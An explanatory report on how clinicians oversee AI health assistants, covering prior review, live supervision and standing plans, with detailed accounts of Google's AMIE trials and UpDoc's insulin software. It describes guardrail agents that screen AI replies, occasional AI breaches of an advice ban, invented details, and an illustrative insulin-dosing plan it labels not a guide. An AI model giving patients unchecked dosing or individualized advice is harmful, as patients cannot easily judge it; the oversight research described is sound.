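# Keeping Clinicians in the Loop for AI Health Assistants: Physician Instructions, Patient Consent and Responsibility

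## What AI health assistants do and where clinicians can enter

A patient-facing assistant is a program that talks to patients directly about their health, by text or voice. People use these assistants to understand test results, look up side effects and decide whether a symptom needs a doctor. Many newer ones can read the user's medical record, and some can book an appointment or request a prescription renewal. Doctors, companies and regulators disagree about how much say a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed health professional) should have over what the program tells a patient.

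### A question about a new medicine

A woman whose doctor prescribed lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, last month might develop a dry cough that keeps her awake and ask an assistant on her phone whether the tablet could be the cause. Such questions are ordinary, and Amazon lists "What are the side effects of the medication my doctor prescribed?" among the sample questions for its assistant. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press story about Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT, rather than her doctor, when she has a question about a symptom.

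If the woman with the cough has connected her medical record, the assistant may have the name and dose of her tablet, the date she started it, her other diagnoses and her latest blood tests. That is enough for a decent answer. Lisinopril belongs to a family of drugs well known to cause a dry cough as a side effect, and a related family seldom does. She should ring her doctor about switching before she stops any medicine, and she should get emergency help if her lips, tongue or face swell.

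But the assistant probably has no record of what the doctor said during the appointment. Perhaps the doctor chose lisinopril because the patient also has a weak heart, so stopping it would do her more harm than raising her blood pressure a few points. Perhaps the cough began a week before she took the first tablet and nobody wrote that down. The record can also be out of date. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns users that a medicine may stay on the list after they have stopped taking it. Connected records are often incomplete, too. EMARKETER's *Verily’s new app merges AI and doctors to personalize health advice* notes that one such product can draw only on providers that share data through linked networks.

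The answer can go wrong in several ways. The assistant might blame the tablet when the real cause is fluid on the lungs. It might suggest stopping the tablet, and the woman might do so without telling the clinic. Or it might give accurate general facts that she applies wrongly to herself. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, distinguish wrong answers caused by missing context or a badly worded question from correct information that a patient misreads because they lack clinical context. They also describe the risk that the assistant's advice contradicts the clinician's and the patient has to choose. Their paper is conceptual, so it helps identify possible failures but does not estimate how often they occur.

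### Models, records and portals

These products use large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next, and that their developers have then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model composes each answer afresh, and has no table of side effects to draw on unless someone connects one. Its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, and two people who word the same question differently may get different advice.

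An electronic health record is a clinic or hospital's computer file on a patient, containing diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and the notes clinicians write after visits. A patient portal is the website or app where patients can see part of that file and send the clinic messages and prescription renewal requests. In the United States each organisation tends to keep its own file, so someone who has moved house twice may have several. Consumer assistants gather these files through intermediaries. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing Copilot Health* that Microsoft's product can import visit summaries, medication lists and test results from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers through a service called HealthEx. Amazon's assistant uses a nationwide exchange for medical records, and Amazon says the assistant can also look at relevant health purchases on its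 shopping site, such as vitamins or a blood-pressure monitor.

When the woman asks about her cough, the software selects the parts of her record that look relevant and adds them to the model's input with her question. The model bases its answer on both. Making an assistant's answer depend on a given source is usually called *grounding*, and a clinician's instructions can serve as the source just as a record can. Grounding makes an answer more specific to the patient, but it cannot correct an out-of-date source, and the model may still misread what it is given. Xie and colleagues cite studies in which current systems had trouble with the order of events in long records and with noisy or incomplete data. The order matters here because the answer to the woman's question depends on whether the cough came before or after the tablet.

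### General information and individualized advice

"Lisinopril gives some people a dry cough" is general health information. It is true whoever reads it, and it appears on the drug's package leaflet. "Your cough comes from the lisinopril, so you should change to losartan" is individualized medical advice, which is a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to one patient.

Anyone may publish general health information, but advice tailored to a particular patient normally has to come from a licensed professional. American states license doctors and forbid unlicensed people to practise medicine, which the law generally takes to include diagnosing and treating a particular person. States examine doctors beforehand because patients usually can't judge whether an adviser is competent. A doctor can also listen to a patient's chest, order an X-ray and phone the patient the following week. If the advice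 is careless, a licensing board can take away the doctor's licence and the patient can sue. Neither remedy has an obvious counterpart when the adviser is a program.

In the small print, companies place their products on the information side of this line. Gross and colleagues write that Copilot Health "is not a substitute for professional medical advice". Anthropic says it designed Claude to send users to health professionals for personalized guidance. Amazon says its assistant is not for diagnosis or treatment without a care provider's support. But the advertised uses seem to fall on the other side. Another of Amazon's sample questions is "What allergy medications are safe with my current prescriptions?", and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that usefully without giving a patient a recommendation about their own medicines.

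Xie and colleagues place the uses of AI health assistants on a scale of risk. General education, fitness coaching and help with preparing questions for a visit are at the low end. Advice about medicines, interpretation that amounts to diagnosis, guidance on whether to seek urgent care, and anything that conflicts with the clinician's judgement are higher up. A single conversation can move along the whole scale, as it would if the woman first asked "is this a known side effect?" and then "should I take tonight's dose?" This makes it awkward to apply one rule on clinician control to a whole product, because the need for control changes from one message to the next.

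### The consumer products and their users

The large technology companies introduced their assistants within about five months. Verily, an Alphabet subsidiary, launched Verily Me on 17 October 2025 (Verily, 2025). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, for a limited group at first (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, and Amazon's assistant for members of One Medical, its chain of primary-care clinics, followed on 21 January (Athni, 2026, *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*). Amazon extended that assistant to its shopping site and main app on 10 March (Ticong, 2026, *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App*). Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health on 12 March and let in paying Microsoft 365 subscribers on 29 May (Paubox, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health preview to U.S. users*).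 On 23 July OpenAI began opening its health feature to adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan. By then it had also changed the design to let ChatGPT draw on connected records, with the user's permission, in any conversation, because more than 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the separate health area.

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health probably still use an ordinary one, and the surveys mostly don't separate them from people who use dedicated health assistants. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 22% to find out about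 treatments and 20% to understand lab results. Two other polls found similar overall shares. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had used them for health in the past year. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* gives the same figure from a December 2025 survey by Rock Health, twice the share a year earlier. In the Rock Health survey, 55% of the people who used chatbots for health had checked prescription drugs and side effects, as the woman with the cough did.

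The companies themselves report far larger numbers because they cover more than one country or count questions instead of people. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft counts over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products.

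West Health (2026) polled more than 5,500 adults with Gallup in late 2025 and found that over half of recent users turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor. In those situations, a clinician often has a view of the case, and the assistant is commenting on a decision that someone has already made. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with only 17% of those aged 65 and over, who take the most medicines and have the longest records. That gap may be closing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among people aged 45 and older and among first-time users.

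Users report high satisfaction, but this is weak evidence of safety because patients cannot easily tell a helpful answer from one that only sounds plausible. In the June survey, 47% of users called the information very or extremely helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. They were much less sure about sharing their data, with just 29% very or extremely comfortable giving a chatbot personal health information and 26% feeling little or no comfort.

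### Where a clinician can enter

There are four points at which a clinician's judgement can get into the advice, and a product may use several of them.

**Instructions written beforehand.** Physicians already give AI health assistants general guidance in advance. Hundreds of them help OpenAI write realistic test cases and criteria for grading answers, and a panel of over 230 advises Microsoft. These physicians have not met the woman with the cough, but her own doctor could write instructions specific to her: if she reports a dry cough with no swelling or breathlessness, tell her the tablet is the likely cause, tell her to keep taking it, and book a call this week. A *standing plan* is a set of such instructions, written in advance for one patient, within which the software may act.

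**Approval before delivery.** In *prior review*, the assistant drafts a reply, and a clinician reads it, corrects it if necessary and releases it. Prior review also covers decisions. Amazon's assistant, for example, sends prescription renewals to a One Medical provider as requests. At Verily, clinicians go through the patient's records and make the health recommendations themselves, while an AI companion answers questions such as when the patient last had a flu vaccination. Athni did not find this pairing in any of the other four products. Prior review makes patients wait for a clinician, so the woman who is coughing tonight may not get a reply until her doctor opens the message on Thursday.

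**Checks afterwards.** In *retrospective review*, the clinician looks at advice or decisions, usually a sample, after they have taken effect. Patients get their answers immediately, and the reviewer can find recurring faults. But the clinician may review a particular patient's conversation too late to help her, or never review it if it isn't in the sample. Software can also do some of the checking. Amazon describes "auditor agents", other AI programs that review conversations as they happen and can send cases to human providers.

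**Taking over the case.** *Escalation* means handing a case from the assistant to a human clinician. Amazon says its assistant does this whenever it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation, but this rule misses cases where the assistant is wrong without registering any uncertainty. Some products do not complete the handover. Copilot Health can search a directory for a doctor who takes the user's insurance, but the user has to make the appointment, and no clinician has the case until then.

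### What the dispute is about

Some people think a clinician should approve every piece of individualized advice before the patient sees it, because an error about a medicine can harm the patient before anyone notices. Google has tested a similar arrangement with AMIE, its experimental system for medical interviews. Others would have the clinician set a standing plan for the software to apply each day, as UpDoc's software does with insulin doses. A third group, including defenders of consumer assistants and of a Utah pilot in which software renews prescriptions, would let the assistant act without prior approval, because waiting also harms patients who cannot reach a doctor.

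They differ on five points. One is what the woman consented to when she connected her record, and whether there is a *consent record*. A consent record is a stored statement of what she has allowed, for which data, purpose, recipient and period.

The quality of human review can also decline. A doctor who has approved two hundred sound drafts in a row may not read the next one properly. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called *automation bias*. It makes the *agreement rate*, the share of an assistant's recommendations that reviewing clinicians accept, hard to interpret, since a high rate could mean that the advice is good or that reviewers aren't checking it carefully.

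The third point is *drift*, a gradual change that nobody decided on in the advice given for the same kind of case. For example, after a company updates its model, patients with a cough might be told to stop the tablet slightly more often than before. People disagree about whether clinicians' instructions and corrections would keep the advice consistent.

The assistant's recommendation may also contradict the doctor's plan. Suppose the doctor's plan is for the woman to keep taking lisinopril, but the assistant has a new kidney test result and recommends that she stop. The assistant could follow the plan, tell her about the conflict, or withhold its answer and call the doctor.

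The last is responsibility. If she follows the advice and ends up in hospital, the doctor who wrote the plan, the clinic that offered the assistant and the company that built it may each have grounds to blame the others.

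## A clinician approves advice before the patient sees it

Under prior review, the woman with the cough can describe her symptoms to an assistant tonight, but she gets no advice on whether to keep taking her tablet until a clinician has read and released the draft answer. Doctors' organisations favour this kind of close physician control, and Google has built a detailed version and tested it with actors playing patients. The software did well and the reviewing physicians liked working with it, but their corrections seldom improved its diagnoses.

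### Why doctors' organisations want a physician in charge

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians and medical students, adopted new policies on AI in June 2026. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* says that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The delegates also told their leaders to press for laws under which AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, warns in the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that autonomous agents would break down the relationship between patient and physician. He calls for "a physician who is actively engaged in any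 kind of clinical decision making".

The argument for approving advice in advance is that patients may act on bad advice before a reviewer catches it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that patients can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice, and concludes that they shouldn't be relied on as a safety check. If the woman with the cough wrongly stops her tablet on Monday and a reviewer doesn't spot the mistake until Thursday, she will have gone three days without it.

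A doctor who reads the draft first can also add what the record lacks, such as the weak heart that made lisinopril the right choice for her. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, says in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* that family doctors learn about a patient's history and circumstances over years and use that knowledge when they diagnose.

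In some medical settings, a senior doctor must co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends this requirement to every piece of individualized advice an AI system drafts. The licensed physician stays accountable for the decision, and so could be held liable for advice the AI drafted.

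But none of the associations' wording quite demands that a doctor approve each message, since a doctor who writes a standing plan is also directing the software. The *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), adopted by the World Medical Association, the international federation of medical associations, in Porto that October, says AI should strengthen human judgement and not replace it. The same paragraph accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, "always under human accountability". Poland's chamber of physicians is stricter in its account of the meeting, where Naczelna Izba Lekarska (2025) reports that the final clinical decision must always belong to the physician. The associations agree on who should be in charge, but they don't settle whether that person must read every message before the patient does.

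### How guardrailed AMIE works

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients and works out what might be wrong with them. In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues described a version with guardrails. It takes the patient's medical history but may not give individualized advice, including advice about tests, referrals or changes of habits. A physician must approve any such advice before the patient sees it. The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview and can review the case when they have time.

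The interview runs by text in three phases. In the first, the program asks about the main complaint, the history of the illness, other symptoms and the patient's background. Before each reply, it updates a running summary and uses it to decide whether to keep asking. It moves to the next phase once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses (a *differential diagnosis*) or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

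In the second phase, the program revises that list at every turn and picks questions that would distinguish between the candidates. For the cough, it might ask whether the coughing began before the first tablet and whether she gets breathless lying flat. In the third phase, it reads a summary back to the patient, asks her to correct it, takes any remaining questions and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

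A worried patient will push for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may well give one. Vedadi and colleagues therefore supplemented the model's instructions with a second program, the guardrail agent, which screens each reply for individualized advice before the patient sees it. Its prompt contains a definition of such advice and many examples, and the team tuned it on conversations that medical students had labelled. If the agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. This limit keeps the patient from waiting too long, but a reply could still contain advice after the third rewrite. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, the system acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

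After the interview, a third program writes a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and examination findings), Assessment (the likely diagnosis and the alternatives) and Plan (what to do next). The program writes the parts in that order, so that the summary of the facts comes before the conclusions based on them, then drafts a message to the patient.

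The physician reads all this on a screen that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit, which they designed with help from ten outpatient physicians. It shows the original conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit any part of the note and the message, then either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

### A trial with actors

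Vedadi and colleagues tested the whole arrangement in a simulation modelled on medical students' practical exams. In each of 60 scenarios, a trained actor played the patient three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision. The 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants had to follow the same ban on advice as AMIE, then write their own notes and draft messages.

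Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit. They didn't know whether a person or a program had done the interview, and they were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. A separate panel of 19 physicians graded the conversations, the notes and the final decisions.

| Share of the 60 scenarios | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
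|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer withheld individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

AMIE kept to the ban on advice about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and much better than the physicians. Graders thought six AMIE conversations broke the ban, but no grader was certain about any of them. The physicians definitely gave advice in 15% of their conversations. Before any reviewer had seen the case, one physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that she needed blood work and a dose adjustment. AMIE also asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms that each scenario's writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups.

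An AI program scored the diagnoses by comparing each answer with the scenario's known condition. AMIE's accuracy rises to 91.7% if the correct condition can appear anywhere on its list of possibilities. Choosing what to do next was harder for everyone. AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the recommended steps, slightly more than the human groups' plans.

The 93.3% acceptance rate includes messages that the reviewer had rewritten. Reviewers saw no clinically significant reason to edit AMIE's message in only 55% of scenarios. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of its plans, commonly because the plan left out an important test or should have sent the patient to a higher level of care. Reviewers also had only two buttons to choose from, and in later interviews some said they had wanted other ways to escalate a case or to contact the patient directly. They might have approved fewer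 messages if they had been given a third option.

Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, so the two figures reflect different doctors and cases. Reviewing AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' work, probably because AMIE's notes were much wordier.

### When physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse

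The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that approval improves advice. The reviewing physician's edits failed to improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of AMIE's scenarios. They improved it in 4 cases, made no difference in 43 and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). Edits helped more often in the human groups, improving 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the others'. The independent panel also judged that the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases.

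This is partly because AMIE's leading diagnosis was already right in 49 of the 60 scenarios, and editing a correct diagnosis can make it wrong but can't improve it. Vedadi and colleagues mention regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to look more ordinary on a second measurement. They also point out that the reviewers had no training for the task, and that reviewers and graders may have disagreed about what belongs in a note. For example, a reviewer who deleted AMIE's long justification to save the next reader time might have lost marks for it.

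The reviewers also changed more than the diagnosis. Their edits improved AMIE's follow-up recommendations but worsened its choice of tests. Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected confabulations, which are details that the program invents or garbles. These errors weren't always trivial. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. But the human interviewers misremembered details at least as often.

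Review seems to have added little to the average quality of AMIE's diagnoses in this trial, and may have reduced it. Prior review may still be worth having, since its defenders mostly care about stopping the rare answer that puts someone in hospital, and sixty constructed scenarios can't measure how often a reviewer would do that. The results do weaken the assumption that a doctor's review improves a draft, and automation bias could make review less effective in a busy clinic.

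Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the trial. It used actors instead of patients, and a text chat leaves out much of what happens in a consultation. The workflow suited the software but was unfamiliar to the clinicians, who don't normally take a history while withholding their opinion, so the comparison probably understates how well the human groups do their real jobs. All the authors worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

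Any product built on this design can enforce the ban on advice only if it can identify advice, and the people labelling earlier AMIE conversations agreed about 80% of the time on what counted as advice. In the trial, a single grader judged each conversation. AMIE asked one actor to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, and it's hard to say whether that was a recommendation or part of taking a history. Under prior review, software makes this judgment thousands of times a day, and whatever it classes as general information goes to the patient without a clinician seeing it first.

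### A Boston clinic with real patients

A different version of AMIE has since talked to real patients. Brodeur and colleagues (preprint, March 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the conversation, this version was allowed to tell patients which diagnoses were possible and, if asked, suggest next steps, presenting both as topics to discuss with the doctor. The doctor was due to get the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

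A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing, with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others;
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

When the chat finished, the supervisor spoke with the patient on the same call, to correct errors and answer questions.

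No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of stops of up to about 3 in 100. The study also had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone the clinic's staff had already judged to need emergency care. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they knew a doctor was watching, which may have kept them from testing the system's limits.

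Schaekermann, one of the study's lead authors, announced a peer-reviewed version in the medical journal *The Lancet* on 8 October 2026, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The peer-reviewed version's figures differ slightly from the preprint's. The number of patients is 98 in news coverage but often 100 in the preprint, because 114 people began, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those also attended their appointment.

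The number of corrections also went up between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint lists three times a supervisor spoke to the patient about the case. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. Hits Radio's account of the journal version has one hallucination (a statement the model made up) and five conversations in which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", which allows for the hallucination having occurred in one of those five conversations. The misdated operation is presumably the hallucination, and the additions probably come from a broader count of what supervisors told patients. Either way, supervisors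 contributed something in roughly one chat in twenty, and none of their contributions met the criteria for stopping the chat.

Both versions include one conversation that a doctor later rated somewhat harmful. According to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. A supervisor was watching live, but the patient read the word as soon as it appeared on the screen. A physician reviewing the draft first could have taken the cancer off the list, or left it on and phoned the patient. The guardrailed version is designed not to mention a possible cancer at all.

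AMIE's diagnoses were still reasonably accurate outside the laboratory. Eight weeks later, a panel took each patient's final diagnosis from their chart. That diagnosis had been on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, among its top three in 75% and in first place in 56%. Physicians compared AMIE's management plans with those of the clinic's doctors without knowing which were which. They found the plans about equally safe and appropriate but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cheaper. The doctors had more information, because AMIE had no access to medical records and could not examine anyone. The patients and doctors never saw AMIE's plans.

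Hits Radio quotes the researchers as saying that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Tzortziou Brown adds that because a doctor supervised every chat in the study, the results cannot establish how safe the system would be without one.

### Which systems really wait for approval

Companies and researchers use "human oversight" for arrangements in which the human acts at very different times. Alan, a telehealth company, offers its members an optional chatbot called Mo for many complaints, but not for high-risk ones. Vedadi and colleagues describe how the company assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or stop the chat and take over, and at the end reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. Even with this much supervision, the patient may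 read a reply and act on it before the doctor reviews it, because the chat is live and the doctor has up to 15 minutes to rate each reply.

Oversight of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, is looser. Clinicians monitor its responses with help from automated checks, and contact the patient if a response was inappropriate or the patient seems to be in danger. They can take over within minutes, which may be soon enough in a mental-health crisis, but the patient will already have read the bad response.

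K Health, a virtual clinic, works more like guardrailed AMIE. Its chatbot takes the initial history and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient, and a physician reviews every prescription before the patient gets it.

| System | What the clinician does | When advice reaches the patient | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | Edits the note and message, then releases the message or asks for a follow-up | After approval | Prior review |
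| K Health | Reads the chatbot's history and handles the case | From the clinician | Prior review |
| AMIE in Boston | Watches live, can interrupt, corrects afterwards | During the chat | Live monitoring |
| Mo | Rates each reply within 15 minutes, can edit or take over | Possibly before the rating | Fast retrospective review |
| Therabot | Monitors replies and contacts the patient if needed | During the chat | Retrospective review with escalation |

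Clinics that let software draft replies to patients' portal messages, for a clinician to edit and send, belong with the first two. The cockpit is more elaborate because it shows the source conversation next to the draft. With only the draft, a doctor could check whether it sounds right, but not whether the patient really said that the cough started after the tablet.

### What approval costs

Live supervision takes the most clinician time of the arrangements described here. In Boston, a physician helped some patients log in and share their screens, then sat through the whole chat and stayed for the debrief. The patient still saw a second clinician afterward. Chats with older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision resource-intensive and regard it as a gold standard for early research. Vedadi and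 colleagues object to it for routine care because the number of patients it can serve depends on how many clinicians are free at that moment.

Reviewing cases later only partly eases that constraint. If a review takes 60% as long as a text consultation, a physician can approve sixteen or seventeen cases in the time ten consultations would take. That would help a clinic with a waiting list, but Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewing and editing took significant effort, and they suspect that AMIE's long notes added to the mental load.

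Prior review helps much less with consumer assistants. Suppose that one in ten of Microsoft's 50 million daily health questions needs individualized advice and that a doctor could approve each answer in one minute, which is surely optimistic. Reviewing those answers would still take about 10,000 eight-hour shifts every day for Microsoft alone. A clinic can feasibly review every answer to its own patients, but it's very hard to see how this could work for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

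Prior review makes the patient wait. How long depends on the clinic's queue, which the trial with actors did not simulate. For the patient with the dry cough, a delay until Thursday means a few bad nights. She could also give up and ask an ordinary chatbot that answers at once, and then the clinician's review would not protect her. In Boston, the clinicians who were supposed to read AMIE's summary before the visit said in 16 of 60 survey responses that they hadn't had the chance, partly because staff had to send the transcripts by email. If a clinic that required prior review had the same problem, its patients would be left without an answer.

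Emergencies are the hardest case. Read literally, Vedadi and colleagues' definition of individualized advice covers telling this woman to go to hospital now because her lips are swelling, since that recommendation is tailored to her symptoms. No sensible clinic would hold such a message for approval, so the system needs exceptions. A clinician has to decide beforehand which symptoms trigger them and what the software should then tell the patient.

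## The clinician sets the plan and the software applies it

A doctor who raises a patient's insulin by two units every few days makes almost the same decision each time. Under a standing plan, the doctor writes down once what should happen at each blood sugar level, and software applies those instructions between appointments. Its messages go to the patient without anyone reviewing them first. Supporters see this as a way to keep the doctor in charge without creating a queue of messages waiting for review.

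### Permission given in advance

Sharif Vakili is a primary care doctor at Stanford and the chief executive of UpDoc, whose software tells people with diabetes how much insulin to inject. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, he says the software may change a dose only because the doctor has permitted it beforehand: "I've neatly bounded what it's allowed to do". He describes the doctor as prescribing a treatment plan for the next six to twelve months, not just the insulin.

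The case for this arrangement is strongest where a treatment needs adjusting more often than patients see their doctor. People need such different amounts of insulin that doctors usually start with a low dose and raise it in small steps. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues write in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023) that doctors typically make these increases at clinic visits three to six months apart, and that many put off increases their patients need. A doctor adds little at each step, because the same rule usually applies. The doctor's judgement matters more at the start, in deciding whether the patient should take insulin, what blood sugar level to aim for and how fast to raise the dose.

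The doctor also has to give full attention only once, when setting the plan, rather than to every draft as in prior review. But a mistake in the plan recurs every time the software applies it, whereas a mistake in an approved message affects only that message.

Developers can base an assistant's answers on such a plan either by giving the language model the doctor's notes to read, or by storing the plan as data fields and having fixed rules compute the answer from them.

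### Notes that the model reads

Suppose the doctor types this into a patient's record: "Start glargine 10 units at bedtime. Go up by 2 every few days if mornings still high. Call us if she goes low." Glargine is a long-acting insulin. A week later the patient asks the assistant, "My sugar was 152 this morning, what should I take tonight?" The software searches her record for relevant passages and copies them into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to write its reply.

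Errors can enter at every stage:

- **The note.** The doctor did not define "a few days", "high" or "low". A nurse who was unsure would ask, but a model may simply pick a number.
- **The search.** It may return last year's note with an old dose, or miss the right line because the doctor wrote "BG" (blood glucose) and the patient wrote "sugar".
- **The answer.** The model may have the right note and still misapply it, for example by raising the dose after one high reading. It may also give way to a patient who insists that the doctor said four units.
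- **The wording.** "You can go up to 12" might mean "take 12 tonight" or "never take more than 12".

A correct answer on Monday doesn't guarantee a correct one on Thursday, and testers can't try every way a patient might phrase the question.

Free text lets a doctor record a wide range of details, such as that the patient lives alone, works nights or is frightened of low blood sugar. The model can then use these details when she asks something nobody planned for. Some existing products are close to this design. Oracle (2026) has released a patient portal whose AI explains conditions and treatments in plain language, and a similar product could convey a doctor's written instructions to patients.

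### Fields that rules compute on

In the other design, the doctor fills in a form, entering each instruction as a number or a choice from a list. Ordinary program code calculates the dose, and the language model only handles the conversation. It prompts the patient for the morning's reading, converts the reply into a number with a date and a label such as "fasting", and passes that to the code. It then relays the resulting dose to the patient.

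The plan below is invented for illustration and is not a guide to dosing. Fasting readings are the blood glucose levels a patient measures before breakfast, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

- Start at 10 units of long-acting insulin once a day.
- Add 2 units if the mean of three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dL.
- Stop all increases and alert the clinic if any reading is below 70 mg/dL.

The patient reports 152, 147 and 160. The mean is 153, which is above 130, so her dose goes from 10 units to 12. Some days later she reports 66. A single reading below 70 halts the increases and alerts the clinic, so the code does not average this one with the others. Low blood sugar can make a person shaky and confused, and in severe cases unconscious, so the plan reacts faster to a low reading than to a high one.

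The same readings always produce the same dose, and a tester can check the code on either side of each threshold before any patient uses it. The tester can't as easily check whether the readings are right. Suppose the patient's next three readings on 12 units are 128, 121 and 66, but the software records the last one as 166. The mean is then 138 instead of 105, and the code does its arithmetic correctly but adds two units for a woman whose blood sugar is already too low.

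Innolitics (2026), a consultancy that helps companies get medical devices through regulation, argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that this is the main danger in such designs. The model is unlikely to invent a dose if code computes it, but it can extract the wrong fact or send it to the wrong place. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many of these errors, and a meter that transmits its readings directly would mean she didn't have to say the number. Neither would catch the error if she measured after breakfast but reported it as a fasting reading.

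Errors can also occur when the doctor enters the plan and when the model reports the result. A doctor may type 100 units instead of 10, so a maximum dose field is useful. If the model is free to rephrase the code's result, it can garble it, so a careful developer would insert the computed number into a fixed sentence.

The invented plan also halts the increases after the reading of 66 without specifying that night's dose. The patient could take 12 units again, go back to 10 or skip the dose. A nurse would notice the gap at once, but software with no instruction for this case may keep displaying 12 until someone from the clinic calls.

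### How UpDoc works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (K253281). UpDoc (2026) did not announce the clearance until 25 June, when it described the product as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Innolitics wondered at the time whether the announcement referred to a newer clearance, but McGuireWoods, a law firm, connects it to the December one.

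The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the product's three parts: a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application that contains a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service.

The clinician uses the portal to choose one of fourteen types of insulin and enter the starting dose, maximum dose, blood sugar target and method of adjustment. The clinician also sets what should happen when the patient reports low or high blood sugar or related symptoms. The patient then logs readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin she has taken, by typing or talking. A Bluetooth meter or a continuous glucose monitor (a sensor worn on the body) can send the readings instead. The cloud application computes the next instruction from the clinician's settings, and the patient gets it in the app.

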